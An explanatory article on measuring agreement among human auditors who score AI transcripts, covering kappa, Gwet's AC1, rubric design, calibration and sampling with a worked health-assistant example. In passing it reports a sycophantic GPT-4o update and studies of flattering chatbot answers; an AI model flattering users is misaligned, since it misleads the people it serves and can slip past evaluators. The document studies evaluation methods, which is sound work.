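# Agreement among human auditors of AI systems: how to measure it, how to weight reviewers, and when a score can be trusted

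## What agreement between auditors can and cannot show

Auditors, or raters, are people who read records of what an AI system said or did and score them against written criteria. Each record, called a transcript or item, is one conversation, one answer, or one run of a system that carries out tasks by itself. The criteria and the scale together make up the rubric. Auditors score for harm, honesty, flattery or quality, and companies rely on the results when they decide whether to release a system. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which the scores depend on the transcript rather than on who read it. To estimate it, researchers have several auditors score the same transcripts separately and measure how closely the scores match.

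In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover the main ways evaluations go wrong, so this 47% is not an estimate of how common the omission is across the field. The 26 include some of the best-known benchmarks, several of which use a fixed program for scoring and have no second rater.

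### A running example

Suppose a company offers an assistant that answers health questions from the public. The assistant must not advise anyone to stop or change a prescribed medicine without referring them to a doctor or pharmacist. An audit team draws 100 transcripts and gives all of them to several auditors. For each transcript, each auditor, working alone, records whether the assistant broke this rule and rates the severity of the harm that could follow from 1 (none) to 5 (grave).

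Two of the auditors finish first. They have given the same yes-or-no verdict on 80 of the 100 transcripts. What has the team learned?

### Why repeatability stands in for accuracy

The team compares the auditors with each other because nobody has a list of the transcripts that truly broke the rule. If there were one, the team would mark each auditor against it, but the auditors' own verdicts are the nearest thing to such a list.

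Klaus Krippendorff, who developed one of the standard agreement coefficients, distinguishes three kinds of evidence a team might want in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*: stability (one person scores the same material twice and gets the same result), replicability (different people with the same instructions get the same result) and accuracy (the scores match a trusted standard). Accuracy is the strongest, but trusted standards are rare, and a team that had one for all its material would not need auditors. That leaves replicability, which Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) also choose in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, where they call it reproducibility.

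This substitution is limited because a reliable score may not be valid, meaning that it may not measure what it is meant to measure. Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that a reliable process is necessary for correct labels but not sufficient.

In the running example, assume that every transcript has one correct verdict. On the 20 transcripts where the two auditors differ, exactly one of them is right, so 20 of their 40 verdicts are correct. On the other 80, they are either both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy must therefore be between 10% and 90%. If they had agreed on all 100 transcripts, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Disagreement limits how accurate a pair of auditors can be on average, but agreement doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Competent people won't be near the minimum, but the reasons for believing so (their training, a sound rubric,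 a few transcripts with known answers) come from outside the agreement figure.

### Auditors who agree and are wrong

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare raters to two witnesses of the same event, who may share a prejudice and both be mistaken. To detect such shared errors, a researcher needs a task with an answer key that the auditors don't have.

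Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people with university degrees a test with known answers. Participants read the step-by-step text that two AI models had written while solving school mathematics problems. Each of the 50 questions marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and asked which of the four, if deleted, would make the model write something different in place of the target. The researchers knew the answer because they had deleted each of the four in turn and let the model continue.

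Individually, the readers were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the readers chose the same option, which is far more agreement than chance would produce. The popular option was correct on 10 of those 25 questions (40%). A team without the answer key would have thought its results on these 25 questions were the reliable ones.

Agreement was only moderate, with half of the group choosing the same one of four options. The consensus still had some value, since 40% is better than the 25% expected from guessing. The readers were not trained auditors, but auditors do much the same task, with the same habits of reading, when they read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted as it did.

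A taste that all the raters share can have the same effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated sycophantic answers, which side with the user whatever the merits, about 9% higher in quality than answers without the flattery. If auditors with that taste scored the 100 transcripts for quality, they would all give the flattering ones higher scores, and so would agree more closely with each other.

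In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that turned out to be markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results and began to withdraw it three days later. The company published no agreement figures, so the episode is not a clean test of auditors using a rubric, but it is a reason not to assume that the dissenter on a panel is wrong.

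The fault can also lie in the transcripts. Caban writes that "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." Suppose the user's side of the 100 conversations came from simulated users who all wrote polished standard English. The auditors might agree perfectly, but their scores would still be a poor guide to how the assistant treats people who write differently.

### Auditors who disagree though each is competent

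The opposite case comes from mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot answers to invented prompts about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and other conditions. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together on the rubric and practice examples, then each scored every answer alone on eight factors, from 1 to 5.

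Agreement was poor on every factor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in graded scores that comes from real differences between the items. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. It was lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly the chatbot states its limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 answers that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4.

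Interviews afterwards showed that the strict psychiatrist gave a high grade only if the chatbot told the user outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not present its answer as therapy. A clinician could reasonably defend either standard.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve disagreement of this kind. That seems too strong for the boundaries factor. One more line in the rubric, stating whether an answer must say it comes from an AI, would probably have removed most of the disagreement. But someone would have had to choose what that line required, and the choice would not have proved either psychiatrist wrong.

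Agreement was also weak among the 27 clinicians in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). They gave 488 ratings of worrying chatbot behaviour, and the ICC for a single clinician was 0.31.

When two scores differ, someone has to investigate to find out why. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists three possibilities when a language model and a person label a text differently: the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one defensible reading. The same possibilities apply when two human auditors disagree, with one auditor in place of the model.

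### Three sources of difference between scores

Auditors' scores differ because auditors make random slips, are consistently strict or lenient, or have different standards of what counts as good. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly treats labelling error as the sum of the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and noise that varies from session to session. Difficulty is a property of the transcript, so it is the same for every auditor, but a hard transcript makes slips and clashes of standards more likely. In an audit, it is useful to separate the stable tendencies into strictness or leniency and differences in standards, because of the two, only differences in standards change the order in which an auditor ranks the transcripts.

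Here are invented harm scores from four auditors for six of the 100 transcripts.

| Transcript | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 2.67 |

Ben applies Ana's standard but made mistakes on transcripts 2 and 4. If he scored the six transcripts again next week, he would probably make mistakes on different ones. Carla scores everything one point higher than Ana. Measurement specialists call this constant tendency the auditor's severity, which is distinct from the severity of the harm. On the yes-or-no question, a severe auditor needs less evidence to answer "yes".

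Ana scores by what would happen to a user who followed the advice, while Dev scores by how the assistant behaved. When the assistant briskly tells a user to stop taking a prescribed vitamin, Ana gives it a 2 and Dev gives it a 4. When it hesitantly hints at halving the dose of a heart drug, Ana gives it a 4 and Dev gives it a 2.

Simple checks mislead here. Dev's mean equals Ana's, so comparing averages would flag only Carla. Carla never gives the same score as Ana, so counting exact matches would make her look like the worst of the four, although she and Ana rank the transcripts identically. The team could correct Carla's scores by subtracting a point from each, and could reduce the effect of Ben's slips by adding more auditors. But averaging Ana's scores with Dev's gives a 3 for every transcript except the third, which erases a distinction they both drew.

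Real panels mix the three. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the lenient psychiatrist averaged 4.19 over all factors and the strict one 3.64. Constant severity alone would not explain this difference, because its size and direction changed with the question. The gap was 1.69 points on boundaries, 1.24 on empathy and between 0.41 and 0.73 on the rest, and the "strict" psychiatrist gave the highest scores of the three psychiatrists on the two factors for potential harm.

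Slips are the easiest to isolate, because the team can ask an auditor to score the same material twice. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts re-scored spoken accounts of what happens on screen. On overall quality, they matched their own earlier ratings at a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.72 for Italian and 0.80 for German. For one type of error, gaps in context, kappa was only 0.04, so even a single expert may have no settled answer to some questions. The Italian expert also never gave the top score, even to human-written descriptions. That looks like severity, but there was no second Italian rater to show whether a colleague would have been more generous.

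Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a language model that judged 2,160 agent runs gave the same verdict on a second call 98.2% of the time, yet its verdicts differed from the benchmark's built-in scoring by more than random variation could explain. The researchers needed human reference labels to find out which was mistaken.

### Three claims that a score may have to support

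Artstein and Poesio hold that how much agreement a study needs depends on its purpose. An audit is usually meant to support one of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of agreement: a verdict on one transcript, a comparison of two systems, or a rate measured against a limit.

A verdict on a single transcript, such as "the assistant broke the rule in transcript 2", requires auditors who agree on individual transcripts of that kind, and high overall agreement is not enough. Artstein describes four people who rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. About half of the replies were deliberately evasive, and alpha for those alone was 0.097. The raters could tell that evasive replies were generally less coherent than direct ones, but not reliably distinguish between evasive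 replies, so a verdict on any single one would have been close to arbitrary.

To compare two systems ("assistant X does less harm than assistant Y"), auditors need to agree on the difference between them. Carla's extra point cancels out if she scores both assistants, but if she scores X and Ana scores Y, it looks like a difference between the assistants. Slips matter less here than in single verdicts because the claim is about averages over many transcripts. If Ana and Dev apply different standards, they could still rank the assistants in opposite orders, even if each is perfectly consistent. Auditors may also disagree more about one system than another. On the boundaries factor, the psychiatrists' scores differed from their common mean by an average of 0.92 points for answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.76 points for answers from xAI's Grok-4.

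Checking a rate against a limit ("the assistant breaks the rule in at most 5% of conversations") requires auditors to agree on what counts as a violation, and differences in their severity do not cancel out here. If one auditor flags 3 of the 100 transcripts and another flags 8, the first passes the assistant and the second fails it. Random errors do not cancel out either when violations are rare. Suppose 4 transcripts break the rule and an auditor gets a random 5% of verdicts wrong. On average, the auditor will catch 3.8 of the 4 violations and wrongly flag 4.8 of the 96 clean transcripts, for a total of 8.6, more than twice the true number. Matching totals are also weak evidence that auditors agree on which transcripts break the rule. If Ana and Ben each flag five transcripts but none in common, they still report the same rate and agree on 90 of the 100 verdicts.

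## Setting up the ratings

Ana and Dev disagreed because nobody had told them whether to score the advice or the way the assistant gave it. An audit team can settle many such disagreements before scoring starts. How the team collects the scores also determines how far anyone should trust the agreement figure.

Two studies of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, suggest how much preparation can matter. In the pilot, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians rated 75 simulated conversations on five dimensions of safety, with at least three clinicians on each conversation. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time, even after the team merged two of the five response options. The team blamed limited training and unclear differences between the options. For the follow-up, described in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*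 (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues trained six clinicians and gave them a form with 30 defined items and four possible ratings. Three clinicians independently rated each of the 90 conversations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and the published counts imply that about 17% of pairs of ratings differed.

Several things changed at once, so the comparison can't show which changes helped. All six clinicians worked for the same company, which Bentley and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated agreement.

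### Writing the rubric

A rubric needs a rule for every case on which two careful readers are likely to differ, because otherwise each auditor invents their own. In the running example, the rules should cover whether a referral counts if it comes two messages after the advice, whether "some people halve the dose" is advice, and what to do if the user had already stopped taking the medicine.

Missing evidence is easy to overlook. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers annotated the same 32 runs of software-writing agents. Many of their disagreements about the stages of an agent's work were over whether to mark a stage "not observed" or "unknown". *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots in mental health conversations with adolescents, has a rule for one kind of missing evidence. If a criterion requires the chatbot to act and it never replied in the relevant part of the conversation, it fails that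 criterion.

The rule for combining findings also affects agreement. In VERA-MH, the most serious finding on a dimension sets the whole rating, so two clinicians who differ on a single item can give ratings at opposite ends of the scale. The most common disagreement in the follow-up was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

People who write a rubric know things that it doesn't state, so their agreement with each other is a poor guide to how well it works for others. The two annotators in *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, had also written its questions. They gave the same label to 81.9% of the answers they both judged, but other people using the same instructions might agree less often. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, tested its finished rubric with two people who had not helped develop it. On 30 randomly chosen episodes, their agreement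 was 0.90 for logic and 0.78 for realism.

### Choosing the scale

A yes-or-no verdict suits the medicine rule, because the company will compare the rate of violations with a limit. Harm varies in degree, so the team has to decide how many points its rating scale should have. More points let auditors record finer differences but give them more boundaries to disagree about.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled corrections in a language model's answers. Their kappa was 0.54 or 0.45 on five levels (the paper gives both figures) and 0.68 when the researchers merged the levels into two. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, reported a larger difference, with 0.58 for a yes-or-no verdict and 0.21 for a five-point severity score.

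A three-point scale may be a poor compromise, because its middle category can be vague. *SAFE-Teen* found that a "partly met" option made it hard to separate partial failures from complete ones. In *Same question, different history* (2026), where two language models did the coding, about four in five disagreements on a three-level scale were between the middle level and one of the extremes. The coders almost never confused the two extremes.

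Agreement can also be higher on a scale with more points. In pilots reported in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), raters judged whether two sentences reported the same scientific finding. Alpha was 0.21 with a yes-or-no question and 0.45 with five labelled points. When similarity comes in degrees, a yes-or-no question forces each rater to choose their own cut-off. The two figures are not strictly comparable, though, since a coefficient for graded scores may give partial credit for near misses.

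Written anchors, which describe what each point means, reduce the need for private cut-offs. For the harm score, the team could use these:

| Score | Likely result if the user follows the advice |
|---|---|
| 1 | No harm |
| 2 | Discomfort that passes without treatment |
| 3 | A problem that needs a doctor's visit |
| 4 | A problem that needs hospital treatment |
| 5 | Permanent injury or death |

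Dev could no longer give a 4 to brisk advice about a vitamin, and Carla would find it harder to add a point to every rating. If the company also cares about the assistant's manner, it needs a separate question for that.

A team that is unsure can collect the finer scores and collapse them later, but it can't recover detail it never collected. It should fix the cut-off in advance, or it will be tempted to choose the one that gives the best agreement.

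#### A comparison of three numeric scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models each score the same 150 items on all three of the scales 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, on subjects such as toxicity, truthfulness and summary quality. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart, with the items in a new random order each time.

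| Scale | ICC, 12 people | ICC, 6 models | ICC, people's mean against models' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The figures for people and for models are for a panel's average score, which is far more reliable than one rater's score. The standard conversion gives a reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student rater on the three scales.

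The number of points doesn't explain the pattern, since 0–100 did nearly as well as 0–5. The best scale also depended on the task. The students were most consistent on 0–100 for summaries (0.963, against 0.930 on 0–5) and on 0–5 for truthfulness (0.881, against 0.826 on 0–100), although with 25 items per benchmark some of these differences may be due to chance. For a team that plans to compare people with a model, the results favour 0–5 over 0–10, but they don't show whether two, three or five fixed points would be best, because raters could enter fractions on every scale.

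### Piloting and calibration

In a pilot, a few auditors independently score a small set of transcripts, compare their scores, and revise the rubric. They repeat this with new transcripts until agreement is stable, as the *ShiJianBench* team did. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that low agreement can come from vague instructions, too little training, or a subjective task. Without a pilot, a team discovers the first two problems only after it has paid for the scores. In the pilots for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), participants found a five-point scale for style confusing, so the researchers replaced it with three levels with explanations.

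Calibration trains the auditors once the rubric is final. They score practice transcripts alone, discuss their differences, and then score another set. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), three clinical experts wrote a rubric for chatbot replies that may discourage users from thinking for themselves, and seven other reviewers applied it in two rounds with a workshop in between. Six of the seven matched the experts' scores more often after the workshop, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. These gains are modest, and the psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues still disagreed widely after a practice session.

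The seventh reviewer got worse and had the lowest overall match with the experts, 69.5%. The researchers dropped this reviewer and reported agreement among the other six.

Dropping the auditor who agrees least with the others always raises the average agreement, whatever the reason for the dissent. In the table of harm scores for six transcripts, pairs of auditors differ by 1.11 points on average. Without Dev, the average falls to 0.78. But Ana, Ben and Carla are no more consistent than before, and Dev's standard may be the one the company needs. Excluding the seventh reviewer is easier to defend, because that reviewer was compared with the experts' scores and not the colleagues' votes. It also changed little. If the reported average match of 78.8% covers the other six reviewers, including the seventh would lower it to about 77.5%.

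Before scoring starts, a team should decide what would justify excluding a reviewer, and it should report agreement with and without anyone it excludes. Bentley and colleagues left one clinician's ratings out of their analysis of how realistic the simulated users were for a reason that didn't depend on the scores, which was that the clinician had helped write the users' profiles.

Auditors' ratings can also diverge again during a long audit. Bentley and colleagues checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha, calculated over all the conversations so far, fell from 0.81 to 0.78 to 0.77. Agreement might have fallen further without the feedback, so 0.77 applies to auditors who get regular feedback.

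### Keeping auditors independent and blind

Once the real scoring starts, each auditor should work alone. If two auditors discuss a transcript first, their scores may reflect one shared opinion, but the agreement figure will still count them as two separate judgments. For the same reason, the agreement sample should exclude transcripts that the group discussed during calibration.

A reviewer who checks a colleague's score isn't rating independently either. At one stage of *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, the second annotator saw the first one's labels for 100 software projects and either accepted or overrode them. An annotator who is unsure will tend to accept the existing label. *SAFE-Teen* avoided a similar problem with automated scores by having clinicians record their own judgement before they saw the machine's.

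Auditors can discuss their disagreements afterwards to settle a final label, but the team should calculate agreement from the original scores. *CUA-SWE* did this, and also disclosed that its second reviewer had already seen summaries of earlier results and some calibration examples.

Auditors shouldn't know which system they are scoring. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six language models after reading a description that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. Before they started, those who read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read the modest one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close, although the description made no difference to the quality of their work. The participants were users giving impressions, and a detailed rubric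 would probably weaken the effect, but hiding the system's name takes little effort. The team should also remove places where the assistant names itself and mix the systems in random order.

Knowing the hypothesis can have a similar effect. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) used three students who labelled answers without knowing the paper's topic. By contrast, in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), all five authors labelled responses, and the panel for *The Granularity Gap* consisted of its author, three relatives and one other person. Such raters may agree partly because they share expectations, not only because they share a rubric.

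### Choosing which transcripts to score

To describe the whole audit, an agreement figure should come from a random sample of the audit's transcripts. Teams often prefer an enriched sample, which includes additional hard or flagged cases, because a random one may contain few violations. In the *UDHRBench* agreement check, at least a third of the 270 answers conflicted with human rights principles. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses 300 samples chosen to cover low, middle and high scores from machine judges, and warns that the resulting agreement figures apply only to that subset.

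Suppose the health assistant has had 1,000 conversations and a keyword filter flags 100 of them. The team scores 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts. Two auditors agree on 35 of the flagged ones (70%) and 48 of the unflagged ones (96%), or 83% of the sample. But flagged conversations are a tenth of the total, so the estimated agreement for all 1,000 is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 96% = 93.4%.

Kappa can move the other way. If both auditors found a violation in 20 of the flagged transcripts and none of the unflagged ones, and each was the only one to find a violation in about half of their disagreements, kappa is 0.58 in the enriched sample and 0.51 after reweighting. It falls because violations are rarer among all 1,000 conversations than in the sample. To reweight kappa, the team counts each flagged transcript twice (100/50) and each unflagged one 18 times (900/50), then calculates kappa from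 the weighted counts. The large weights make the result less stable. One more disagreement among the unflagged transcripts would lower the estimated agreement by 1.8 percentage points.

Reweighting works only if the team knows how it chose each transcript and has a random sample from every group. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reviewed all 530 cases on which two machine judges disagreed and a random 100 on which they agreed. The authors overturned 10 of those 100 labels, which suggests that about a tenth of the agreed labels nobody checked are also wrong. They settled each label by discussion, so these cases can't show how well the human reviewers agreed.

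### What to keep

The team should store one row for each score, not just the final label for each transcript. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists annotator codes and completion times among the details worth keeping.

| Record | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Each auditor's original score | Calculating agreement, and trying other ways to combine the scores |
| A code for each auditor | Estimating severity, weighting reviewers, and comparing a machine judge with individual people |
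| Time and order of scoring | Checking for drift, fatigue and copying |
| How the team selected the transcript | Reweighting an enriched sample |
| Repeat scores by the same auditor | Separating slips from differences in standards |

Recording when each rating was made can expose problems that scores alone would hide. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that university deadlines spread out the later work and lowered its quality. Agreement as high as 0.98 would also be expected if annotators sometimes sat together and compared answers, so a team that sees this pattern should ask its annotators whether they did.

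Of the records they need, teams most often lack repeat scores, which show how an auditor rated the same item a second time. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language-processing research and found that it rarely reports whether annotators agree with themselves. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues propose using self-consistency to tell careless work from a sincere difference of opinion, because an auditor who dissents in the same way twice probably has a different standard.

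In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts and later relabelled some of them. Agreement, measured by alpha, averaged 0.442 between a person's earlier and later labels and about 0.32 between different people. Experts were more consistent, with an alpha of 0.514 between their own earlier and later labels. Much of the disagreement between people probably arose because each person labelled inconsistently, though some labels may have changed because people learned.

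It also matters which items are repeated. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators re-scored 250 texts, and the correlation between their scores rose from weak to 0.678. But the set seems to have included many texts on which they had initially disagreed widely, and extreme gaps tend to shrink on a second try even if nobody has learned anything. Random selection avoids this problem. In the running example, each auditor could re-score 20 randomly chosen transcripts a few weeks later, mixed with new ones and without warning.

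High self-consistency can't replace a second auditor. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a study of medieval Latin grammar, had only one annotator, who made the same decision on repeated phrases more than 99% of the time but points out that a second annotator might have decided differently.

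## Measuring agreement on yes-or-no verdicts

Percent agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of transcripts on which two auditors give the same verdict. It is 80% for Ana and Ben, the two who finished first in the running example. Percent agreement is easy to calculate and understand, but it doesn't account for chance agreement. Two auditors who answer "no" to almost everything will agree on almost every transcript, even if neither has read any of them.

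### Computing kappa by hand

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the observed agreement between two auditors (Po) with the agreement expected by chance (Pe). Pe is the agreement expected if each auditor kept their own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but their verdicts were statistically independent.

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is 1 if the auditors always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

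Suppose Ana and Ben gave these verdicts on whether the assistant broke the medicine rule:

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ana: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Each auditor said "yes" to half of the transcripts. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "yes" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of transcripts and both would say "no" on another 25%, so Pe is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

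Now suppose they audit 100 transcripts from a better assistant, which seldom breaks the rule:

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Ana: no | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Raw agreement is again 80%. But two auditors who each flagged 15% of transcripts at random would agree on 74.5% of them (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22.

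Ana and Ben disagreed on 20 transcripts in each audit. Unrelated auditors would have disagreed on 50 in the first audit and 25.5 in the second. Ana and Ben avoided 60% of those expected disagreements in the first audit and 22% in the second, and these percentages are the two kappas.

Most of the agreement in the second audit comes from the 75 transcripts that both auditors passed. At least one auditor flagged each of the other 25, but both flagged only 5, and chance alone would produce about 2. This matters because auditors often look for rare violations, and the company will act on the flagged transcripts. If it disciplines a supplier or retrains the assistant based on Ana's 15 flags, it should know that Ben passed 10 of those transcripts.

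When there are few flags, changing a few verdicts can also shift kappa considerably. If both reviewers had said "yes" on two of the items they disagreed about, one in each direction, kappa would have risen from 0.22 to 0.33 in the second audit, but only from 0.60 to 0.64 in the first.

### Three or more auditors

Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971, extends the idea to larger panels. For each transcript, the team calculates the share of auditor pairs that agree, and Po is the average of these shares. To get Pe, the team pools everyone's verdicts, finds the proportion in each category, squares the proportions and adds them. The formula for kappa stays the same. Because Fleiss' kappa pools the verdicts, different people can rate different transcripts, as long as each transcript has the same number of ratings.

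Suppose a third auditor joins the second audit and the votes are as follows:

| "Yes" votes out of three | Transcripts | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 19 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 70 | 1 |

Po is (74 + 26/3) / 100 = 0.827. The panel cast 45 "yes" votes out of 300, or 15%, so Pe is 0.745 as before, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.32.

With more than two categories, an overall figure can hide a category on which the auditors hardly agree, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises calculating each category's contribution separately. The margin of error that software prints for Fleiss' kappa may also be wrong. In *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, the statistician Kilem Gwet showed that the usual variance formula, which widely used packages have included, is invalid for confidence intervals.

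### The dispute over low kappas

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox, and statisticians still argue about whether the problem lies in the coefficient. *AdversaBench* (2026), a benchmark for provoking language models into bad answers, makes the same criticism that kappa falls sharply when one verdict dominates, even if the judges agree on the hard cases.

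Critics of Cohen's kappa object mainly to its definition of chance agreement. In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet argues that raters classify textbook cases with little error and guess only on the difficult ones, whereas Cohen's formula calculates chance agreement as if every rating were independent of the other rater's. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* adds that raters may put most cases in one category because they correctly recognise that most cases belong there, and kappa does not credit that expertise.

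Critics object that kappa depends on how common violations are as well as on how accurate the auditors are. Suppose two auditors each judge 90% of violations and 90% of clean transcripts correctly, and make their mistakes independently. If half of the transcripts break the rule, the auditors agree on 82% of them and kappa is 0.64. If only 5% break the rule, equally accurate auditors still agree on 82%, but kappa is 0.25.

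A "yes" verdict is less reliable, however, when violations are rare. When half of the transcripts are violations, 90% of an auditor's flags are correct. When 5% are, only 32% of the flags are correct, and the rest are on clean transcripts. The score of 0.25 understates the auditors' skill, but it is about right as a measure of how well their verdicts separate violations from clean transcripts in this particular set, which is usually what matters in an audit.

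A rare category does not always make kappa low. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) analysed the verdicts of two veterinary eye specialists who examined 60 dogs and decided, for each eye, whether the dog was fit to breed. The specialists approved around nine in ten left eyes and around nine in ten right eyes.

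| | Left eyes | Right eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Both approved | 52 | 51 |
| Both rejected | 1 | 6 |
| Disagreed | 7 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Rejections were rare for right eyes too, but the specialists mostly rejected the same ones. For left eyes, they agreed on one rejection and disagreed about seven.

Kappas from audits with different violation rates are hard to compare, as the critics say. When Kowalska and colleagues kept the seven disagreements in the left-eye data but made the numbers of joint approvals and joint rejections nearly equal, kappa rose to 0.77. So a drop in kappa after a company fixes its assistant's most common violations doesn't show that its auditors have become worse.

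### Gwet's AC1

Gwet proposed a different coefficient, AC1, for cases like this. It uses the same formula as kappa but another value for chance agreement. For two categories, if π is the average of the two auditors' rates of "yes", then

Pe = 2π(1 − π)

Gwet reasons that auditors can agree by chance only on transcripts where at least one of them guesses, and that a guess produces agreement half the time. Pe is therefore half the share of such transcripts. That share is unknown, so Gwet estimates it as 4π(1 − π), which is 100% when "yes" and "no" are equally common and approaches zero as either verdict becomes nearly universal.

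In the first audit, π is 0.50, Pe is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa. In the second, π is 0.15, so the estimated share of verdicts that involve guessing is 51%, and Pe is half that, 0.255. AC1 is then (0.80 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.255) = 0.73, which is higher than in the first audit even though kappa is lower.

AC1's estimate of guessing is its weak step because it depends only on the mix of labels. Even if an assistant's rare violations of the rule were all hard to spot, AC1 would still count most verdicts as certain.

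Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2π(1 − π) is also the rate at which two unrelated raters with the same "yes" rate would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. It can also be high when the raters' verdicts are unrelated. If two auditors each independently flag 15 of 100 transcripts, the expected AC1 is 0.66. If they never flag the same transcript, they agree on 70, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is then 0.60, the same as in the first audit, where Ana and Ben jointly flagged 40 transcripts.

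This is a serious defect for a safety audit, since a team could report a respectable AC1 even if its auditors had never agreed on a violation. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has some separate use, but they object to interpreting it with the verbal labels that others devised for kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, uses those labels for AC1, as do many later papers.

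### Agreement on "yes" and on "no"

A simpler way to handle rare violations is to measure agreement on each verdict separately. Let a be the number of transcripts that both auditors flagged, b the number that only the first flagged, c the number that only the second flagged, and d the number that both passed.

Positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

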